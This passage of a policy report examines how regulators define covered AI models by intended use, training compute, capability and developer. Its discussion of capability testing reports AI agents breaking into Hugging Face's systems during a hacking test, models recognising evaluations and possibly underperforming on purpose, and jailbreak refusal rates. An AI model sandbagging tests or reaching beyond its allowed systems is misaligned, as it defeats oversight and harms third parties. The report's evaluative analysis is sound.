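The experiment was small and both models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The researchers also judged the answers by the FDA's 2022 guidance, which was revised in 2026. The revision is still strict about urgent decisions, so the emergency answers would probably still count as device-like. But such output does not make a model a device unless its maker intended a medical use.

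### The FDA and generative AI since November 2025

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, about generative AI for mental health. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription program offering therapy to a patient with major depression who did not want conventional treatment. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the advisers hesitated to recommend it without a clinician's oversight for higher-risk patients, including children, adolescents and people at risk of suicide. The hypothetical program had a declared purpose, but William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the same meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, MedTech Dive reported.

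Regulators have had less trouble with products that have a narrow declared purpose, even when those products contain a general model. On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a prescription app that helps adults manage insulin, according to the agency's database as cited in Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). According to the law firm Steptoe, a language model talks with the patient, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. The FDA put the app in the same product category as drug dose calculators. In Europe, the tool Prof. Valmed uses ChatGPT to search a curated database of guidelines and published research for clinicians. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that it was certified as a class IIb device in 2025.

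The US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. UpDoc advertises its language model, so the department apparently does not count a device as generative when a fixed algorithm makes the medical decision.

Developers of consumer chatbots declare no such purpose. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, the day after the FDA revised its guidance on decision support, and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare on January 11. Both let people connect their medical records to a chatbot, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The FDA's new guidance does not help classify them because it addresses only software for health care professionals (Covington, 2026).

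Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in January that the agency would not pursue products that simply provide information, as ChatGPT and Google do. "We're not going to outrun that lion," he said in a television interview reported by MeriTalk. In March he told Healthcare Brew that society had decided to accept the risk of an occasional inaccurate medical answer from such services. These remarks are the closest the FDA came in 2026 to a decision on consumer chatbots, and they have no legal force. By August Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner.

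The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, makes the opposing legal argument. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but Martin and Peile reply that the FDA can also infer intent from a product's design and from how customers use it. People will predictably ask the chatbot about a lingering cough to avoid paying for a doctor. Martin and Peile argue that if OpenAI has not built in safeguards against this, diagnosis is part of what it designed the product to do.

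This reasoning could make almost any capable chatbot without safeguards a medical device, since ordinary ChatGPT also answers questions about coughs. The argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI gave it a medical name and invites users to upload their records.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices that proposes judging risk on two scales. The first is how much the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of this: giving information without directing action, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The second scale is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. The grid resembles the international one of 2014, but adds a place for software that acts alone.

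The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not settle which products are devices. It acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI now in health care may fall outside the FDA's focus, but it gives no guidance on where the boundary lies, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. It also leaves open whether the agency already has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

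If a product is a device, the FDA would still evaluate the finished product for its intended use, not the underlying model. But it recognizes that such a product may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. It is therefore considering assessing the product's competence, loosely following how doctors qualify, with benchmark tests and then checks in clinical settings. This would be partly like the generalized assessment that Weissman and colleagues suggested.

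The FDA also proposes letting model developers file confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications with the developer's permission. If a developer declined, device makers using its model would have to apply without that information.

In response to the paper, which leaves out model developers, groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but asks the agency not to apply them to software outside the statutory definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

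Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. That would mean giving up intended use as the test. A lawsuit described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* also doesn't depend on how the product is labeled. It alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

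As of September, commercial chatbots remained outside the FDA's oversight. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments on its paper by early November but had not yet set a policy. A policy may take a while. According to Covington, the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later.

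## Defining by training compute

A compute threshold avoids the question of what a general-purpose model is for, because it depends only on how the developer trained it.

### The case for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) starts from scaling laws, patterns researchers have observed across many training runs. As developers use more compute, a model's loss (the error in its predictions) falls fairly steadily, and models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. A more capable model can help with more dangerous projects. People also rely on it more, so its mistakes matter more.

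Practical abilities improve less smoothly than loss. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers as either right or wrong. The institute replies that whether an answer is right is often what matters. It sees the unpredictability as a reason to have a threshold, because a model trained at a new scale may have dangerous abilities that nobody has noticed.

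Compute also has practical advantages over test results. Because companies plan their compute before a large training run, a law can require them to protect the model from theft while they are still training it. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because a developer that cuts it while using the same methods will get a weaker model. The same developer could lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less able. A cloud company that rents out chips can also check how much computation a customer has used without seeing the training data or the model's design.

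The cost of compute keeps small developers out of the regulated class. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. They called the rental price they used optimistic, and the institute's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* put the cost of 10^26 operations above $100 million. This protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $7 million by 2031.

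Heim and Koessler nevertheless call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute predicts loss imperfectly, loss predicts ability imperfectly, and the danger from an ability also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Some narrow models are dangerous with very little compute. The institute notes that MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours when its users set it to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic.

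Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute only as an initial filter. In their view, a crude measure should trigger duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The safeguards the developer needs should then depend on the test results. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and does a fuller assessment only if it does. The institute likewise calls the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

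Current laws partly follow this design. The EU requires developers whose models exceed its threshold to evaluate those models and reduce the risks they find. The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test their models against them, so each company designs the second stage itself.

Later testing can correct over-inclusion by showing that a model above the threshold is harmless, but it can't correct under-inclusion, because nobody has to test models below the threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 addressed this problem for models trained mainly on biological sequences by setting their threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general figure. President Trump revoked the order, and the state frontier laws have no equivalent.

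### How developers count operations

The usual rule of thumb for a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the network), and D is the number of training tokens (the words and pieces of words the model learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two of them, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes the other four.

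A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU threshold and below the American one. Suppose the developer then uses another 7 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and crosses the American threshold too.

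The formula assumes that every parameter helps to process every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a developer that entered the total parameter count would overstate the compute.

Developers can also calculate training compute from hardware use. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they multiply the number of chips by the seconds the chips ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed for six weeks, perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, enough for the original training of the example model.

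The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A company could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.15 × 10^25, and so fall below the threshold. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

### What counts toward the total

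The EU, California and Illinois all add later training to the original run, but the EU rules are much more detailed. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute from all activities meant to make the model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training (the large initial run), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, apart from listed exceptions. California and Illinois have no such list. Their laws name only fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes for California.

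| Computation | EU guidelines | California and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, even for data the developer discards | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
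| Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is data that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the EU total includes the compute for generating all 100. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of private training data for its successor. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to the successor's total, even if the developer discards most of the text.

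Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, is one way a model can be more capable than its counted compute would suggest. The developer must count the compute used to generate those outputs if they are private, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. A model with a total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP therefore stays below the EU threshold even if it learned from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

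Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that developers and their customers fine-tune models too often to recount the compute each time. They also found that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the compute, and at most about 14 percent apart from one small robotics model. This last point does not hold for a model like the one in the example, whose reinforcement learning takes almost twice as much compute as its pre-training. Under their rule, the model's counted compute would stay at 3.6 × 10^25, and the American laws would not cover it.

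Heim later helped write *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that took a broader view. It recommended counting by default all computation that directly changes the parameters of a deployed model. The study said that this advice would probably have been different a year earlier, and cited the recent arrival of reasoning models as an example of how fast the field was moving.

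The Commission also uses compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose, a classification that brings lighter duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. Its indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the draft guidelines set the figure at 10^22. To justify the final figure, the Commission estimated that eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters each had used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that by July 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

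This lower threshold allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it can do just one thing well. The Commission also counts less compute toward this threshold, including only what directly changes the model's parameters.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the lower threshold as 10^23 at the end of July 2026. The law firm refers to guidelines issued in 2026 but gives two different dates for them, so it is unclear whether the Commission has revised its counting rules. The 2025 guidelines do not bind developers. They set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

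### Notification and rebuttal in the EU

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before the large training run begins, so the company planning the 3.6 × 10^25 model would have to give notice before the model existed. It must report its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. A company whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life.

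A company that wants to rebut the presumption sends its arguments with the notification and bears the burden of proof. It can use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The extra duties apply while the Commission reviews the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

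The rebuttal becomes easier as the field advances, because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones of the time. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been near the frontier in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 by the institute's estimate. Its developer would have a much better case for rebuttal today. Rebuttals can correct for a threshold that has become too low, but only for one model at a time. Each one also takes work from both the company and the Commission.

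The Commission can designate models below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein design model trained with 10^24 FLOP, partly because the Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is general-purpose, although it designs proteins and does not generate the language, images or video that the guidelines use to identify such models. A company can ask for a reassessment from six months after designation, but the European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

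The institute describes the EU threshold as sufficient but not necessary for putting a model in the top tier. It is sufficient only by default, because providers can rebut the classification. Executive Order 14110 made its threshold both necessary and sufficient for its reporting duties, and the state laws do the same for general-purpose models.

California's legislature had considered a broader definition. The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have included later models that reached the same performance with less compute. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed this test and added a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. *California SB 53* (2025) contains neither test, but it acknowledges that models from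 smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and says that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The public can't see which models the EU presumption covers. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one. Mätzler reports that the AI Office asked providers of these models extra questions in its August requests for information, so the office does distinguish them in practice. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among more than 30 recipients of the requests, but that the Commission did not release the full list of recipients.

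In Illinois, a developer's transparency reports will show which models it considers frontier models. The law does not require those reports to state training compute, so readers can't check the compute count themselves.

### A proposal for measuring and updating the EU threshold

Erben and colleagues propose requiring developers to report two estimates of training compute, one from the model's parameters and one from the hardware. If the company in the example reported 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from its parameters but its chip records implied twice as much, the regulator would know to investigate. It could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

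Some companies might not report a training run. Cloud providers could help regulators find unreported runs, but Erben and colleagues thought it unclear whether the AI Act gives the authorities access to the providers' data. Outside checks on compute, which Heim and Koessler cite as one of its advantages, may therefore need new legal powers.

The study also recommends that companies notify the Commission in stages. A company would first give notice three to four weeks before training, when it commits its chips, and would send more detail after training and again when the model is final. The early notice would give the regulator time to prepare but little information about risk, because there would be no model to test yet.

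Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the state laws, because a threshold of 10^25 would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The enforcement authority would review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how far better algorithms have reduced the need for compute. They also suggested tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25.

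These reviews would have to weigh better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, against a regulator's limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with AI, which are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues deal with this conflict by tracking the leading models instead of a fixed level of ability. This suits the EU Act, which also compares models with the leading ones. It would suit SB 53 less well, because a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen would still be dangerous after 20 stronger models appeared.

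## Defining by capability

A capability definition covers any model that can do certain dangerous things, however its developer trained it. Unlike SB 53, it would include a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. It would leave out a mediocre model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

### The case for measuring ability directly

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions built on several layers of proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose. A capability definition removes one of these proxies, training compute, so it still covers a model that reaches the same hacking ability with a tenth of the compute.

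Two American think tanks published calls for such a definition in 2026. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado asked Congress to have the definition written by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. CAISI would consult companies, base the definition on abilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly. Maldonado objects that under current laws two models with identical abilities can face different rules, for instance because one developer used distillation. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for Third Way, Sexton (2026) accepts training compute as a workable proxy for now but wants a federal law letting officials, working with CAISI, designate models by capability.

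Maldonado also wants the regulated class to stay small, which can conflict with defining it by dangerous abilities. A law might cover models that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Only a few models may qualify today, but if training keeps getting cheaper, hundreds might qualify in a few years, all of them dangerous in the way the law describes. Lawmakers have to choose between keeping the threshold fixed and raising it as the field advances. Raising it keeps the class small but releases older models that are still dangerous.

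Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set a threshold that moves as the best models improve. They count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best, that is, at least as good as the best model's a year ago. The faster progress is, the more models and systems qualify, because last year's best model is then further behind today's.

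Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that a model trained on specialized data might be dangerous in one field but score too low on general benchmarks to meet their definition. They suggest that a law could use several thresholds, one for general ability and others for particular risks, and cover any model that meets at least one.

### Attempts to write capability into law

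President Biden's order of October 2023 had a definition based on dangerous abilities. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a "dual-use foundation model" is one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

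- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- evading human control through deception

A model also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to do these things, and safeguards don't exempt it. The definition would therefore cover a chatbot that refuses every question about pathogens, if a user could easily retrain it to answer them. It would not cover an equally dangerous model with 8 billion parameters, which is below the minimum size.

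The order directed the Department of Commerce to set and update technical conditions for deciding who had to report to the government, rather than relying on this wording. In the meantime, it applied compute thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23. The reporting duties began when a company showed an intent to build such a model, before there was anything to test. Even with a finished model, people could disagree about what counts as a high level of performance or a serious risk.

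President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). According to Maldonado, the first model to pass 10^26 operations was Grok 3, released the following month. While the order was in force, its compute threshold may have covered models in training, but it never covered a released general-purpose model.

The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered a new model if it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well on common general benchmarks as a model trained on 10^26 operations in 2024. Because the test relied on expected performance, it could apply before training began. For example, if a developer in 2027 expected to reach that performance with only 2 × 10^25 operations, the draft would have covered its model from the start.

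This wording had two weaknesses. General benchmarks don't separate dangerous abilities from harmless ones, so a model that was excellent at translation but useless for making weapons could qualify. The standard of comparison was also hypothetical. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* put the most capable models of the time at 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so developers would have had to compare their future models with one that nobody had released.

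Legislators replaced the comparison with the $100 million cost floor. The draft covered models that passed either test, but the final bill covered only those that exceeded both the compute threshold and the cost floor, so the second test now excluded models instead of adding them. A state agency could have reset the compute threshold from 2027, but not the cost floor, which the bill fixed. Even if the agency had lowered the threshold far enough to reach the model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, that model would have stayed exempt, because training it would have cost about $14 million at the prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024.

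The EU uses training compute to presume that a model has high-impact capabilities, but Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. When the Commission designates a model as having equivalent capabilities or impact, it must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, and the numbers of registered business and end users.

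The Commission could designate a distilled model that matches the most advanced models despite using only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Because it can also consider impact, it could designate a somewhat weaker model with an enormous number of users. The EU wording doesn't require any particular dangerous ability, and the level of capability it requires rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that can take over a hardened company network would meet the wording of Executive Order 14110 for as long as that ability posed a serious risk, but would meet the wording of Article 3(64) only while it kept up with the most advanced models.

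In June 2026, the federal government again defined AI models by capability, this time without a compute figure. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to develop secret benchmarks of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough at hacking to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order bars using this process to create mandatory licensing. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model with expert knowledge of pathogens but poor hacking ability would not qualify.

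The threshold is secret, and the government will share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy prevents developers from training models on the test questions, but it also prevents them from working out for themselves whether the order covers their models. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out that taking part is voluntary but receiving the label is not, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. In mid-October the framework for developers was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish, among other things, which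 models it covers.

A secret threshold can work in a voluntary program, but it would be harder to use in a law that fines companies for failing to report, since a company could plausibly say it had no way of knowing the law covered it.

### The thresholds developers set for themselves

Leading AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, and Illinois will require large developers to have them. OpenAI's framework, which dates from December 2023, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by meeting either of these conditions:

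- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions during training and testing.

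Almost four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of this material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account.

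Because of the finding, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened the safeguards, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

The Critical level contains no score, so someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one is. A perfect benchmark result didn't settle the matter for OpenAI. A company can make that judgment with its own experts, but a regulator using the same words would have to defend its judgment against a developer that disagreed, perhaps in court. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran most of these tests and decided what they meant, although in this case its conclusion delayed its own product.

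According to the August announcement, OpenAI tightened its controls when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the dangerous level. A law could similarly presume that a model is above the threshold once early tests raise serious doubt about whether it is below, and leave the developer to show that it isn't above.

### What a hacking test can establish

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the institute's hardest test of this kind so far. Zero Energy is a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find, so a model had to discover its own way through.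 The table uses figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If the law covered models that can solve Zero Energy unaided, these results would clearly put both Astra models inside the regulated class and GPT-5.6 Sol outside it, with no borderline cases. They also show how quickly a model line can cross such a threshold, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July. As recently as April, no model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to do so.

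The institute had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer. A test that every new model passes no longer shows which one is best, which is a problem for a definition based on the most capable models. It matters less for a definition based on a fixed level of ability, because a model that passes meets the definition however many others pass.

But a setup error makes it less certain which ability the test measured. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models began with more access to the company's internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The results are strong evidence that the Astra models can take over such a network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the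 two abilities separately in the next version.

The attack was also easier because no security staff were watching for it, and probably harder because there was no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, so it offered fewer ways in but was simpler to navigate. The institute acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the clear difference in the table depends partly on how long the testers were willing to wait.

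A statute that relied on such a test would have to specify in advance the model's starting access and tools, the number of attempts, and a limit on time or spending. If a model can solve a network for $10,000 but not for $500, the spending limit determines whether it crosses the threshold, and the cost of solving the network will fall.

The law would also have to say whether testers should leave the safeguards on. The institute turned them off, which is consistent with Executive Order 14110. OpenAI's own figures support that choice. When its testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters might have stopped some of the rest, but a thief who copied the model could run it without them.

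Different evaluators can also reach different conclusions about one model, and a company could cite whichever suited it. The AI Security Institute said that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, an outside evaluator, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities and posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its attacks did not succeed against "fully hardened" targets. Both findings may be correct, because the evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed meaning.

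The size of the jump between models depends on the test too. On Irregular's shorter, single-skill challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 percent in simulated network attacks and 85 percent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent in both. The two models were almost level at avoiding detection, with scores of 51 and 52 percent. A law with a 90 percent threshold would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol if it used the network challenges, but not if it used the vulnerability challenges.

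Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for people. This is a serious problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave, since it might behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. In tests of ability, a pass is more reliable than a failure, because a model can't fake breaking into a network but could deliberately underperform if it recognized the test.

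The AI Security Institute called its own results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools or more effort might bring out further abilities. Success in a sound test is good evidence that a model belongs in the regulated class, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, so lawmakers should be slow to exempt a model on the basis of one failed test.

Tests also cover only the abilities that someone thought to look for. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses a way to regulate unknown abilities, based on how US law treats chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs permission. An AI law could cover models that regulators don't yet understand and stop covering each one as they become familiar with it. It would be hard to decide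 when a model is different enough to count as unfamiliar, and a regulator would probably fall back on a proxy such as compute.

### Learning about an ability too late

Because developers can test only a model that exists, a capability definition can impose duties before release but not at the start of training.

Government testing just before release leaves a developer little time to meet any duties that depend on the results. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published the document describing the model's safety on November 17. If the law had based OpenAI's duties on the institute's results, the company would have had a few days to comply.

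Developers can discover a system's dangerous abilities before they finish building it. OpenAI was still building Astra when it tightened its controls in August, so a law could require tests at set points during training, such as each time the total compute doubles. A dangerous ability might still appear just after one test and go unnoticed until the next.

Forecasts could close some of this gap, as the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 assumed, but their recent record is poor. According to Thesis9, the AI Security Institute repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber ability during 2026 but still did not expect a model to solve Zero Energy on first use. An ordinary developer, who has a commercial reason to expect modest results, is unlikely to do better.

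Testing can itself be dangerous. *Path to Astra* describes an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve network controls and monitoring. A developer whose model may be good at hacking needs an isolated environment before testing it. To require one, a law needs a trigger that is known before the test, such as the planned training compute or the size of the company.

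## Defining by developer

A company knows its revenue and spending before it trains a model, so a law based on those figures can apply from the first day of training. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for such a law. The law would cover the few large companies that develop the most advanced AI, and would regulate how they behave as well as what their models can do.

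### The case for regulating the company

Rules about testing and releasing models would not prevent some dangers, because those dangers have little to do with any particular model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. Another might not vet the people it hires, and one of them might sabotage its safety systems.

Other dangers come from combining models. Suppose a company has one model that is an excellent autonomous agent but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model trained on non-public information about making biological threats. Each might pass its own tests, but the two could be dangerous together. A system of dozens of small models working in parallel raises the same problem, since each may fall below a compute threshold. Because the company controls all the models, a law that regulates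 the company can require it to assess them together.

Brundage and colleagues take a similar view of audits. They want auditors to examine a company's security, governance and internal use of AI, because a model can cause harm even if no customer uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many authors, so it isn't independent support.

Companies also change more slowly than models. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models by reasoning at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and math, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used too little compute to fall under the bill. A test based on OpenAI's spending would have worked the same way before and after this change. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect legislators, most of whom are not AI experts, to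 find it easier to track which companies spend billions than how they train models. In mid-2025 they counted five to ten such companies in the United States.

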